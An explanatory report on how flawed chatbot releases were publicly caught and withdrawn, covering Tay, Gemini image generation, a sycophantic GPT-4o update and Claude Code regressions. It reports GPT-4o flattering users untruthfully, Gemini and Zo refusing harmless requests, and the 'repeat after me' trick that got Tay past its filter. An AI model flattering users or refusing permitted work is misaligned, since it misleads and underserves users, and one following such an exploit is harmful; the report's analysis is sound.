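# Rapid public detection and rollback of flawed chatbot releases, 2016 to 2025

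## What has to happen for the public to catch a flawed chatbot and its maker to withdraw it?

Companies run the best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, on their own computers and change them often. Sometimes a change introduces a flaw that the company's tests miss and users find first. In March 2016, Microsoft took Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter, offline after it posted racist messages. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people because some of them misrepresented historical figures. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users even when this was untruthful or against their interests.

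Public detection means that users, journalists or onlookers discover a flaw after release. Strictly, a rollback replaces a released version with an earlier one, but people also use the word for switching off a product or feature.

### What a developer can change, and so can break

A present-day chatbot runs on a trained model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turn a piece of text into a reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model in ChatGPT. Engineers start from a base model and train it further on good answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the engineers rate them with a set of scores called reward signals, and the training adjusts the weights so that higher-rated responses become more likely. One signal may measure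 whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The developer decides how much each signal counts, and a mistake in that balance can change the model's manner in every conversation, even if it doesn't produce a wrong answer to any particular question.

OpenAI made five major updates of this sort to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. Its staff often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one new model, so a fault can arise from the mixture even where each ingredient looked harmless. (Tay predates this recipe, and picked up part of its language from the people who wrote to it.)

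Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from outside the weights, including from the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The developer can rewrite this prompt without retraining the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, the Claude apps place one at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic revises it periodically. The revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, so a flaw that comes from the prompt can appear in the app and nowhere else. Even a short addition to the prompt can cause a flaw. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the code worse, and Anthropic removed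 it four days later.

Filters are another layer, and they can fail by letting through what they should stop or by stopping what is harmless. When Google added image generation to Bard, which it soon renamed Gemini, it included filters against pictures of named people and guardrails against violent or sexually explicit content, according to its *Bard's latest updates*. The pictures came from a separate model, Imagen 2, which Google had tuned for the purpose, so the word "model" may cover more than one system in a single product.

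Finally, the fault can be in ordinary program code, which controls, among other things, how much of a conversation the model sees. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, highlighted one such bug in Claude Code. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead the code cleared it again on every later turn, and Claude seemed forgetful, although the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic made two other faulty changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026, one of them the instruction to be less wordy. Each of the three changes reached a different group of users on its own schedule, and as a result users reported wildly different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A user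 sees only a bad answer, but the developer needs to know where the fault is, because that determines what to undo.

### The usual checks before release

Developers have several chances to find a flaw themselves. In an offline evaluation, they run the new model on a fixed set of prompts and score the answers. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things, but any such set contains only what somebody thought to include. In a spot check, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk with the model and judge how it behaves. This can reveal problems that the scores miss, but the developer then has to weigh the staff's impressions against the scores.

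An A/B test gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour and ratings with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. In a staged rollout, the developer widens access group by group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that staging can help reveal malfunctions before a model is widely available. Staging works only if the stages last long enough for someone to notice a problem, and OpenAI completed the rollout of its April 2025 update in about a day.

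In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's safety evaluations could stop a launch. They dealt mostly with the harm a malicious user could do. The company used its tests for deception and hallucination (the confident invention of facts) more to track overall progress than to decide whether to launch. For its most advanced models it added red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

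### From the first bad answer to the withdrawal

Some flaws will get past all of this. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangerous models after release, gives two reasons that also apply to milder faults. People use these models in far more ways than a developer can test, and some problems appear only when a model interacts with other systems or is misused in unexpected ways. Before a released flaw goes away, a user has to encounter it, the example has to spread, and the developer has to accept that the flaw is real and reverse the change.

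Users encounter a flaw sooner when more people use the product and when their requests trigger it more often. For example, a flaw in how a chatbot depicts eighteenth-century statesmen stays hidden until someone asks for a picture of one.

A single bad answer proves little, because chatbots can answer the same request differently each time, and the person who received the answer cannot easily tell whether the fault is a recurring one. A pattern emerges once many people compare examples. Tay posted its replies publicly, but ChatGPT's conversations are private, so its users had to publish the evidence themselves. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes them doing so with screenshots over a single weekend.

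Convincing the developer that a fault is real can be the slow part. A large service receives complaints every day, even when nothing new is wrong. If reports of a new fault don't stand out from these and the company can't reproduce the problem, it has some reason to doubt its users, though they may be right. When Anthropic began to look into reports about Claude Code in early March 2026, it at first had trouble telling them from the normal variation in feedback, and neither its employees' own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

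These steps give two measures. Suppose users are first exposed to the flaw at time *t*₀, the developer accepts that it is a flaw at *t*₁, and users stop encountering it at *t*₂. The detection delay, *t*₁ − *t*₀, covers every step up to and including acceptance, and the response time is *t*₂ − *t*₁. A company can be slow on one and quick on the other. Better monitoring shortens the detection delay, while a stored earlier version or a ready-made switch shortens the response time.

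Outsiders can date *t*₁ only from a public statement or a post-mortem, the developer's published account of what went wrong. Staff may have been convinced hours or days before the company said so. Where that happened, the published dates make detection look slower and the response faster than they were.

### Ways to reverse a release

O'Brien and colleagues list restrictions that a developer can place on a released model, from blocking particular users and capping the number of prompts to cutting power to the data centre. Blocking users does little about a flaw that every user encounters. In the three main cases, the companies relied on four other methods.

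The bluntest way to withdraw a chatbot is to take it offline. The developer only needs control of the servers or the account, and doesn't have to know what caused the fault. Everyone who relied on the product loses access to it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Tay had been running for only 16 hours, so hardly anything depended on it. They worry that companies will become less willing to pull a model once many other firms have built applications on it. Those applications may break, and the customers may move to a competitor.

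A developer can pause one feature and keep the rest of the product running if the two can be separated. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people but left the chatbot running, as Raghavan (2024) explained for the company in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. This method does not suit a flaw in tone, because tone cannot be switched off separately.

A developer can also edit the system prompt. This is quick because it doesn't require training or replacing the model, but it works only as far as the model follows the new instruction, and the tendency learned in training remains in the weights. OpenAI used such an edit to reduce the harm while it prepared a more thorough fix.

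The more thorough fix in that case was to restore an earlier version, the only one of the four methods that is strictly a rollback. The developer must have kept the old model in working order and have reason to think it lacks the flaw. When it is unclear whether earlier versions share the flaw, O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing one or more of them as well. Restoring a model takes time on a service of ChatGPT's size. OpenAI needed around 24 hours, which it attributed to keeping the system stable and avoiding new problems. A rollback also removes any improvements the update made. Microsoft and Google had no useful earlier version to restore, because Tay was a new product and Gemini's image generation was a new feature.

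### Why hosting makes the difference

All four methods work only if the developer still controls the model, as it does with a hosted chatbot. Users send messages to the company's computers and get replies back, so when the company changes what runs there, the change reaches everyone, including people who never heard of the flaw.

Some developers publish the weights instead, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine. Nobody can then recall all the copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such releases irreversible. Sites that distribute models can delete their copy, which deters casual users, but others may have stored the files or posted them elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it. Products that firms built on the old weights also have the flaws.

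In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that by then several people had downloaded the model and put it back online. Nobody had caught it misbehaving, so this was not a case of public detection, but it shows that a response within hours, which would have been excellent for a hosted chatbot, can be too slow for a downloadable one.

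Hosting a chatbot lets a company withdraw it, but not what it has already written. Several of Tay's racially and politically charged exchanges were still on Twitter after it stopped posting, according to eWeek.

### The three main cases in figures

Tay went online on 23 March 2016 and signed off just after midnight on 24 March. The moment in between when Microsoft accepted the flaw is not public, so the two measures cannot be separated.

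Google's dates are clearer. Its regional launch notice, *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024), is dated 1 February. Complaints rose sharply on Wednesday 21 February, according to Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024), and Quartz quoted Google as saying the same day that it was "aware" of inaccuracies. Google paused the generation of images of people on 22 February, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024). Counting from launch may slightly overstate the delay, since Raghavan wrote that one part of the problem, the refusal of harmless requests, had grown "over time".

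For ChatGPT, the count starts with the rollout on 24 April 2025. According to CTV News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem on Sunday 27 April. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that every user was back on an older version by late Tuesday, 29 April. The three days from rollout to acknowledgement are a minimum, because users in the A/B test had used the new model before the rollout. Altman also blamed "the last couple of" updates, which suggests that some of the flattery was older.

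| Case | Release date | Flaw | Detection delay | Response time | Kind of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft) | 23 March 2016 | Racist and abusive posts | Unknown; about 16 hours together with the response time | Unknown; within the same 16 hours | Shutdown of the product |
| Images of people in Gemini (Google) | 1 February 2024 | Historically false pictures; refusal of harmless requests | About 20 days | About 1 day | Pause of one feature |
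| GPT-4o update in ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 24–25 April 2025 | Sycophancy | At least 3 days | About 2 days | Edit of the system prompt, then return to an earlier version |

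## Why was Microsoft's Tay offline within a day?

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team built Tay to study conversation and gave it the slang of a 19-year-old American woman. People could write to it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. According to Microsoft's description, quoted by The Next Web, most of Tay's language came from "public data" that the team had anonymised, cleaned and filtered. An editorial staff that included improvisational comedians supplied other material.

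### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay posted its first tweet at 8:14 am on Wednesday 23 March 2016, according to Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*. Know Your Meme, a website about internet jokes, is not a strong authority, but it gives clock times that the press reports omit, and they are consistent with other accounts that Tay was online for sixteen hours. At first Tay exchanged banter with its followers. At about 2 pm Eastern time, somebody posted about it on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking outsiders. Others there began sending Tay Nazi slogans and messages about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video-game world, and posted screenshots of its replies.

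These first attempts were fairly haphazard. A user seems to have posted a more reliable method at around 8 pm, nearly six hours after the thread opened and about four hours before the shutdown. If someone wrote "repeat after me" to Tay, it would tweet whatever came next. By the end of the night, Tay had tweeted calls for genocide and denials of the Holocaust.

Microsoft may have begun to intervene during the evening. After some users tried to get Tay to endorse Gamergate, it started answering questions on the subject with almost identical lines, including "All genders are equal and should be treated fairly." The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) took this as a sign that the team was correcting Tay before the shutdown. The inference is weak, because a rule set before the launch that caught only certain phrasings would have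 produced the same replies. If it is correct, Microsoft recognized that something was wrong some time before it took Tay offline, and part of the sixteen hours was response time.

Shortly after midnight, Tay signed off with "c u soon humans need sleep now". It had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), or about 100 a minute. Much of the cleanup came afterwards. The Washington Post's reporter saw one offensive tweet disappear on Thursday morning while writing about it, and Microsoft also blocked users who had provoked such tweets, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft's Chatbot Became a Racist Jerk After Less Than a Day* (2016). Inverse found that Tay still answered private messages on Twitter with excuses such as "visiting the engineers for my annual update".

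Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. The company first said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", and that these responses reflected how some people were talking to it. It later blamed a "coordinated effort by some users". On Friday 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, published an apology, which Vanian (2016) reported the same evening in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Lee said he was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" and promised to keep Tay offline until Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

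Tay came back online five days later. Microsoft said it had switched the account on by mistake during testing. On the morning of 30 March, Tay tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop that Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, described as the bot talking to itself. It posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling its followers' feeds. Know Your Meme puts the total at 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, after which Microsoft shut Tay down again. If that figure is right, Microsoft detected the fault and responded within about 15 minutes, though this time the fault was obvious.

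According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told software developers that day that the company had "quickly realized that it was not up to the market". He said Microsoft was "back to the drawing board", but Tay did not return.

### What Tay copied and what it composed

The "repeat after me" command let any user make Tay post their words. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduced one exchange in which a user tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay replied that it did not comment on such issues. The user then gave the command, and Tay posted the remark. Whatever made Tay decline the first time evidently did not check text that Tay was repeating.

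Users could exploit Tay's picture feature in a similar way. Tay could circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, so users sent it pictures of Hitler. According to *TayAndYou*, a critique by the machine-learning blogger Smerity, the captions came from a small set, which made it easy to get an offensive pairing by trying repeatedly.

Many of Tay's worst tweets copied users' words, according to The Verge, which searched Tay's timeline, and The Washington Post, though neither gave a count. Others were not copied. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Asked by another user whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay said it was made up. The Verge also found that Tay had called Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, a hero in one tweet and denied that she was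 a real woman in another, without being asked to repeat either opinion.

Replies like these look like the output of a program that joins words that often occur together. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) explains the Holocaust answer by saying that Tay could identify the word as a noun and connect it with other words, but had no knowledge of the event or of what denying it means. The contradiction about Jenner also suggests this, because a bot that had adopted the trolls' politics would have been more consistent.

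The source of Tay's offensive associations remains unclear. The popular explanation is that Tay learned them from the trolls that afternoon. Microsoft encouraged this explanation in its first statement and with its slogan that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. In a Wired report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the head of an artificial-intelligence start-up guessed that Tay continually added its own conversations to the text it drew on.

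Smerity thought it entirely possible that Tay learned nothing after launch. Some replies that people had admired or condemned were almost exact copies of tweets posted before Tay's public release, including one that was a month old. On this view, the training data was already toxic, and the trolls only drew out the toxic parts. An outside search at the time looked for phrases that trolls had planted and Tay later reused unprompted, and found none.

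Microsoft could say whether Tay's model changed during the day and whether one user's slurs could carry over into its replies to others, but it never has. The company did not name the type of model, and it described the training data only as "public data". On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. If Tay did only that, one user's slurs should not have appeared in its replies to others.

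The origin of the repeat command is uncertain. *Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, attributes it to a rule left over from ALICE, an open-source library of scripted chatbot responses, and argues that Microsoft's testers should have removed it. Microsoft has not confirmed this. If it is true, the function that did most of the damage did not use machine learning.

### Tests with friendly users

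Lee wrote that Microsoft's team had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. Lee said the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience". Such tests show how the bot treats people who want a pleasant conversation, but they can miss what hostile users will do within minutes. Lee admitted to a "critical oversight" for the kind of attack that followed but did not specify what the team had overlooked.

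Microsoft had given Tay scripted answers on some difficult subjects, including the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold in 2014, and perhaps Gamergate. Such answers are safe but cover only the subjects someone thought to list, and a list of current controversies may leave out the Holocaust because decent people don't consider it controversial. The scripted answers also weaken the defence that nobody could have foreseen trouble, since Microsoft is unlikely to have scripted a reply about Garner if it had expected only small talk.

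Microsoft's confidence came partly from XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it had released in China in 2014. When Tay launched, XiaoIce was talking with 15 million people on the social network Weibo, according to Fortune's launch-day report. Many of them told it about lost jobs and broken hearts. Lee's team hoped to repeat that success in the United States. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft's similar bots in China and Japan had not failed as Tay did.

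XiaoIce had a long record with a very large number of users, but it operated on a heavily censored web where, as Vanian pointed out, the authorities would probably have shut down the sort of people who attacked Tay. Its millions of conversations without an incident, though good evidence about its own users, were therefore poor evidence of how Twitter's users would behave, and more conversations of the same kind would not have helped.

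### A coordinated attack or a lack of care?

Microsoft said that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". The attack was real, and Tay would probably not have produced so many Nazi slogans on its first day if /pol/ had not found it. "Coordinated" may be a little strong, because BuzzFeed News described a looser process in which people saw that the trick worked and joined in.

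The attack cannot explain the replies that nobody was trying to get. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) describes one such reply. Its reporter teased Tay for not saying whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's, and Tay answered with a remark about Swift and rape. The reporter was not part of any campaign and had done little to provoke the remark.

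In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, the computer scientists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) place the responsibility on the developer. They argue that ordinary code does not change after release, so someone at the company understands it well enough to trace an error to its cause. Learning software, which they define as software that changes its program in response to its interactions, keeps changing after release. Its developers cannot know how it will behave, and they are aware of this. They should therefore expect surprises and guard against them before release, and "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse" for failing to do so.

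The three conclude from this that developers have an added duty of care. They say developers should control the environment in which the software first learns, ideally with volunteers. Developers should also test it for longer than other software and be open about what they don't understand. A body like the review boards that approve university experiments on people should examine such projects, and the law should do more to protect the public.

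Miller and colleagues also argue that shutting Tay down very quickly does not excuse Microsoft. They call the shutdown "reactive, not proactive" and say that staff should have watched Tay closely, especially in the first 24 hours. They think that with proper monitoring, the public would have seen none of the offensive tweets and the trolls would have concluded that Tay was immune to their efforts.

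Human reviewers could have read Tay's tweets before they appeared. Tay averaged 100 tweets a minute, so if each took ten seconds to review, about 17 people working at once could have kept up, with more needed at busy times. That is a lot of staff for a research project but not for Microsoft, which could also have made Tay tweet more slowly.

Their argument is weak because it applies to Tay only if Tay changed through contact with the public, which is the least certain part of the story. If the repeat command was a fixed rule, a tester could have found the problem before launch by typing "repeat after me" and a slur, without any special theory of learning software.

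The case for monitoring still holds. Microsoft let strangers publish under its name at a rate no one was checking, which was risky whether or not Tay learned from them. The attack caused Tay to fail on its first day, but it required no skill and succeeded because of how Microsoft had designed and tested Tay. Lee nearly conceded this when he accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

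### A flaw that people wanted to show

Tay's failure was very easy to notice because its tweets were public by default and more than 50,000 people were following it within a day. Anyone could see from a single tweet, without expertise, that a call for genocide was wrong. As Smerity observed, with 96,000 tweets in a day, people were also almost certain to find whatever insults Tay could produce.

Trolls on /pol/ deliberately searched for Tay's flaws, shared the method that worked best and published each success because they wanted an audience. In one afternoon and evening, they in effect did the hostile testing that Microsoft had left out. Public visibility also exposed Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, when it posted antisemitic replies on X, formerly Twitter, in July 2025.

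People targeted by these users also published evidence. Zoe Quinn, a game developer whom Gamergate supporters had harassed for years, posted a screenshot of Tay insulting her at another user's prompting. She wrote that any designer who had not asked "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed. Microsoft could delete the tweet but not her screenshot. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) noted more generally that screenshots of Tay's tweets remained after the tweets were deleted.

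It is still unclear whether the public noticed Tay's flaw before Microsoft did. Miller and colleagues point out that Microsoft never said whether it was reacting to Tay's tweets or to the outcry about them, and suggest it may have left Tay running as long as it could to learn more. The outcry had little time to build, since the trolling began at about 2 pm and Tay was offline soon after midnight. The public could therefore have caught the flaw during only about ten of the sixteen hours Tay was online.

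### Zo, the cautious successor

Microsoft released its next English-language chatbot, Zo, in December 2016, first on Kik and later on other services. The company designed Zo to shut down conversations about politics, religion and other contentious subjects. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Zo could end the exchange with a line such as "im better than u bye" if a user persisted.

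Zo's design did not prevent every offensive remark. In July 2017, Zo told a reporter in a conversation about healthcare that the Qur'an was violent, and news sites in the United States and India reported it. But the design replaced Tay's main fault with a less obvious one. In July 2018, Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported in Quartz that Zo would discuss Christianity but refused to engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, whether positive, negative or neutral. According to The Hustle's *Why, though?*, Zo would not talk about the Middle East even with a user who said they lived there. A filter that treats one religion as a normal topic and two others as hazards is biased, even if each refusal seems polite on its own.

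About nineteen months after Zo's launch, Stuart-Ulin called it "politically correct to the worst possible extreme", but the criticism caused far less reaction than Tay had. Zo remained in service for months afterwards. Microsoft retired it from one platform after another between March and September 2019, and there is no public sign that its refusals were the reason.

Several things probably protected Zo. Most of its conversations were private, and screenshots of a bot changing the subject are dull. Trolls gained nothing when Zo turned them away. To see the bias, a user had to ask about several religions and compare the answers, which few people do in casual chat. Microsoft also had less reason to regard the behaviour as a defect, since it had built Zo to avoid these subjects.

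## Why did Gemini's images of people run for three weeks and then stop within days?

Gemini's image generator produced some pictures that were obviously wrong, like the tweets of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and some polite refusals that were easy to overlook, like those of Microsoft's chatbot Zo. Even so, almost three weeks passed before Google acknowledged the obvious errors.

### Twenty days, then one

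Google launched free image generation in Bard on 1 February 2024, in English and in most countries. On 8 February it renamed Bard Gemini and began offering it as a phone app in the United States, according to Google's *Release notes*.

The earliest known public complaint appeared on Reddit the next day. Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* (2024) reproduces it. The user had asked for a photo of a blonde-haired, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman and complained of getting "an Indian woman with dyed hair". When the user objected, Gemini replied that it couldn't generate such images. DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, had produced an image of a white woman from the same request. The post collected about 660 upvotes in twelve days, and similar posts followed on Reddit's ChatGPT and Bard forums.

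The complaint reached a large audience ten days later. Late on 19 February Debarghya Das, a former Google engineer, wrote on X, "It's embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist". He attached screenshots of Gemini's pictures of Australian, American, British and German women, most of them women of colour. The post drew 4.1 million views. The next evening the writer Frank J. Fleming proposed a "new game", getting Gemini to draw a white man, and shared its response to a request for a pope. That post drew 18 million views. Garcia's *Google AI chatbot mocked and ridiculed for generating bizarre woke images* credited Fleming with noticing the problem first, but the Reddit user had raised it eleven days earlier.

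On the afternoon of Wednesday 21 February, Google admitted that Gemini was "missing the mark", and on Thursday morning it paused images of people. The detection delay was twenty days: eight before the first known complaint, ten while complaints stayed mostly on Reddit, and two between Das's post and Google's admission. The response took less than a day. Only the last three days, from Das's post to the pause, can fairly be called rapid.

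Google may have tried a smaller fix before the pause. *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, by Robertson for The Verge, describes tests of the app on Wednesday. Gemini refused to draw Nazi-era German soldiers on Robertson's desktop computer, but the app on a colleague's phone still drew a 1943 soldier as a Black man and an Asian woman, among others. The refusal could have been a hasty block that had not yet reached phones, or just the app's usual inconsistency.

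Bringing the feature back took much longer than switching it off. AI Incident Database's *Incident 645*, a collection of press reports on the case, includes a Quartz report that a relaunch was expected in a "few weeks". Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reported the return on 28 August, six months after the pause. Google announced in *New in Gemini* that a new model, Imagen 3, would generate images of people, at first only for paying subscribers and in English. Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported that free accounts began to get the feature about a year after the pause. Google's release notes list the launch and the new model but not the pause.

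### When variety is an error

Raghavan attributed the pictures to two faults, one of which was that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where it shouldn't.

In one of Raghavan's examples, a user asks for a picture of someone walking a dog. The request doesn't specify the person's race, sex or age, and Gemini has users all over the world. If every picture showed a young white man, the results would be narrower than the request. Varying the people improves the results and can't make any picture inaccurate, because the dog walker isn't a real person.

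Robertson asked Gemini for "a US senator from the 1800s". It returned what appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man, and described the results as "diverse". This request doesn't mention race or sex either, so a rule that adds variety wherever the user has left something open will treat the senator like the dog walker. But the date rules out some possibilities, since no woman sat in the Senate until 1922, and the first was white. To avoid the error, the system needs enough knowledge of history to work out what a request implies as well as what it states.

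The second fault was that Gemini had become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* describes tests in which reporters asked for a picture of a white person and Gemini declined each time, replying that the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race".

It is unclear whether Gemini treated all races alike in these refusals. In The Daily Dot's *Why Google's new AI Gemini accused of refusing to acknowledge the existence* (2024), a reporter asked for a white person and for a Black person, and Gemini declined both. The same article mentions a user on X who asked for "happy white people" and got a gentle lecture, then asked for happy Black people and said he got a result. Gemini's answers varied between attempts, so a few tries can't show whether it treated races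 differently.

The two faults were worse together than either was alone, because a user who gets the wrong picture will usually ask again and name the race they want, and Gemini had started to refuse that kind of request. The Reddit user from 9 February seems to have run into both faults in one conversation.

### The bias Google was trying to correct

Google faced a real problem with how image generators depict people. A generator learns from captioned pictures, mostly from the American and European web, and tends to draw what those pictures most often show for the words in a request. When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, people who asked for CEOs usually got white men, according to Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024).

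AI-generated images of people can be more skewed than the real population. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes the newspaper's earlier test of Stable Diffusion XL, an open-source generator. When asked for a person receiving social services, it drew only non-white people, most of them dark-skinned, although 63 percent of food stamp recipients in the United States were white and 27 percent were Black. When asked for "a productive person", it drew only white people, nearly all men.

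The thorough remedy is to train on better-balanced pictures, but sorting billions of them is expensive. In July 2022 OpenAI took a cheaper approach. When a request for a person left out race and sex, its system added words such as "Black" or "female" without showing them to the user. The first results were sometimes awkward, but Ars Technica noted that OpenAI refined its instructions over time and mostly avoided the trouble Google ran into. The method can therefore work if developers identify the requests that should be left unchanged.

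Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* describes recent corrections of this kind that still produced too little variety, and others that added it where it did not belong. Gemini's historical pictures are an example of the second problem.

### What Google did not explain

Raghavan wrote that Google had "tuned" the feature but did not say how. Tuning could mean training a model further, changing its instructions or filtering its results.

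Several outlets reported that Gemini rewrote users' requests before passing them to Imagen 2, the model that drew the pictures. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* described this as likely but unconfirmed by Google. Ars Technica thought the system inserted terms such as "South Asian" and "non-binary", based partly on a user's claim to have persuaded Gemini to describe its own instructions. That claim is weak evidence because chatbots can invent such descriptions.

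A better clue is an exchange recorded on Know Your Meme. A user asked Gemini for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early computer-chip company. Gemini declined and offered a written description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the visible request had mentioned neither. Gemini would plausibly answer this way if the system had added those words to the request without showing the user.

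Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post a second possibility, that Google generated more pictures than it displayed, ranked them by skin tone and showed the darker-skinned people first. If Gemini rewrote prompts, Google could tell it not to change those about historical subjects, as Ars Technica suggested, but that instruction would not affect a ranking step.

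Google also left out when the excessive caution began, what share of the pictures were wrong, which tests it had run and whether any employee had seen the fault before the public did. It declined to answer The Washington Post's questions. An Associated Press story carried by WSVN, *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, called Raghavan's account a "partial explanation". *The Gemini Incident Continues*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called the account "highly disingenuous", mainly because Raghavan never explained how Google could have failed to notice the fault.

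The programmer John Carmack proposed that companies publish these hidden instructions and stand behind them, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024). If rewriting was the cause, publishing the instructions might have revealed the problem sooner, because readers could have noticed a missing exception for history without generating any pictures.

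### Why so few people noticed

Most people probably never asked for a picture that would have exposed the fault, though Google has not published how often users requested historical scenes. The results of ordinary requests could look fine. A user who asked for a teacher and got a Black woman, for example, had no reason to complain. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter tried six everyday requests, including ones for a teacher, an engineer and a gay couple, and Gemini produced white people for them.

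Even Das's screenshots were ambiguous. Women of colour live in all four countries, as Robertson noted about similar requests circulating at the time, so no single picture was false. Only a pattern across many pictures could suggest a fault, and Das warned that other people's results might differ. Pictures of popes or medieval kings are easier to judge, but critics sometimes claimed too much about those too. The Washington Post pointed out that several cardinals then considered possible popes were Black, and that archaeologists have evidence of Black people living in Viking-age Britain.

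The complaints became more convincing as people learned what to ask for. The first concerned one blonde woman and later ones concerned women of various nationalities. Complaints about popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers came only after Das's post had suggested what was wrong. By then people were choosing requests to expose the fault. Many were right-wing users who, according to The Daily Dot, were testing Gemini because Google had a reputation for promoting diversity. Like Tay's trolls, they wanted to publish what they found, but they could expose the fault with a plain request instead of a trick.

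People with much larger audiences joined the criticism late. Ars Technica reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Google, posted a cartoon attacking Gemini on Wednesday night. Google had already admitted the fault that afternoon, but the cartoon may have hastened the pause. The New York Post put one of the pictures on its front page on Thursday.

The case of Meta's image generator suggests that such a fault can last even longer if nobody looks for it. Ars Technica's reporters noticed in December 2023 that the generator seemed to add diversity in a similar way. The Times of India reported on the generator's historical errors, such as showing people of colour as Founding Fathers, only after the uproar over Gemini.

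### Politics, overcorrection or poor testing?

Many critics believed Google had left white people out on purpose. BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'* suggested that old posts by Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, might explain why. The technology analyst Ben Thompson told Krawczyk on X, "You straight up refuse to depict white people".

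This is partly true. Google deliberately widened the range of people in its pictures, a choice about values that people may object to. Even while apologising, it called the result "generally a good thing", and Morris quoted Krawczyk as saying that Google would keep doing this for open-ended requests.

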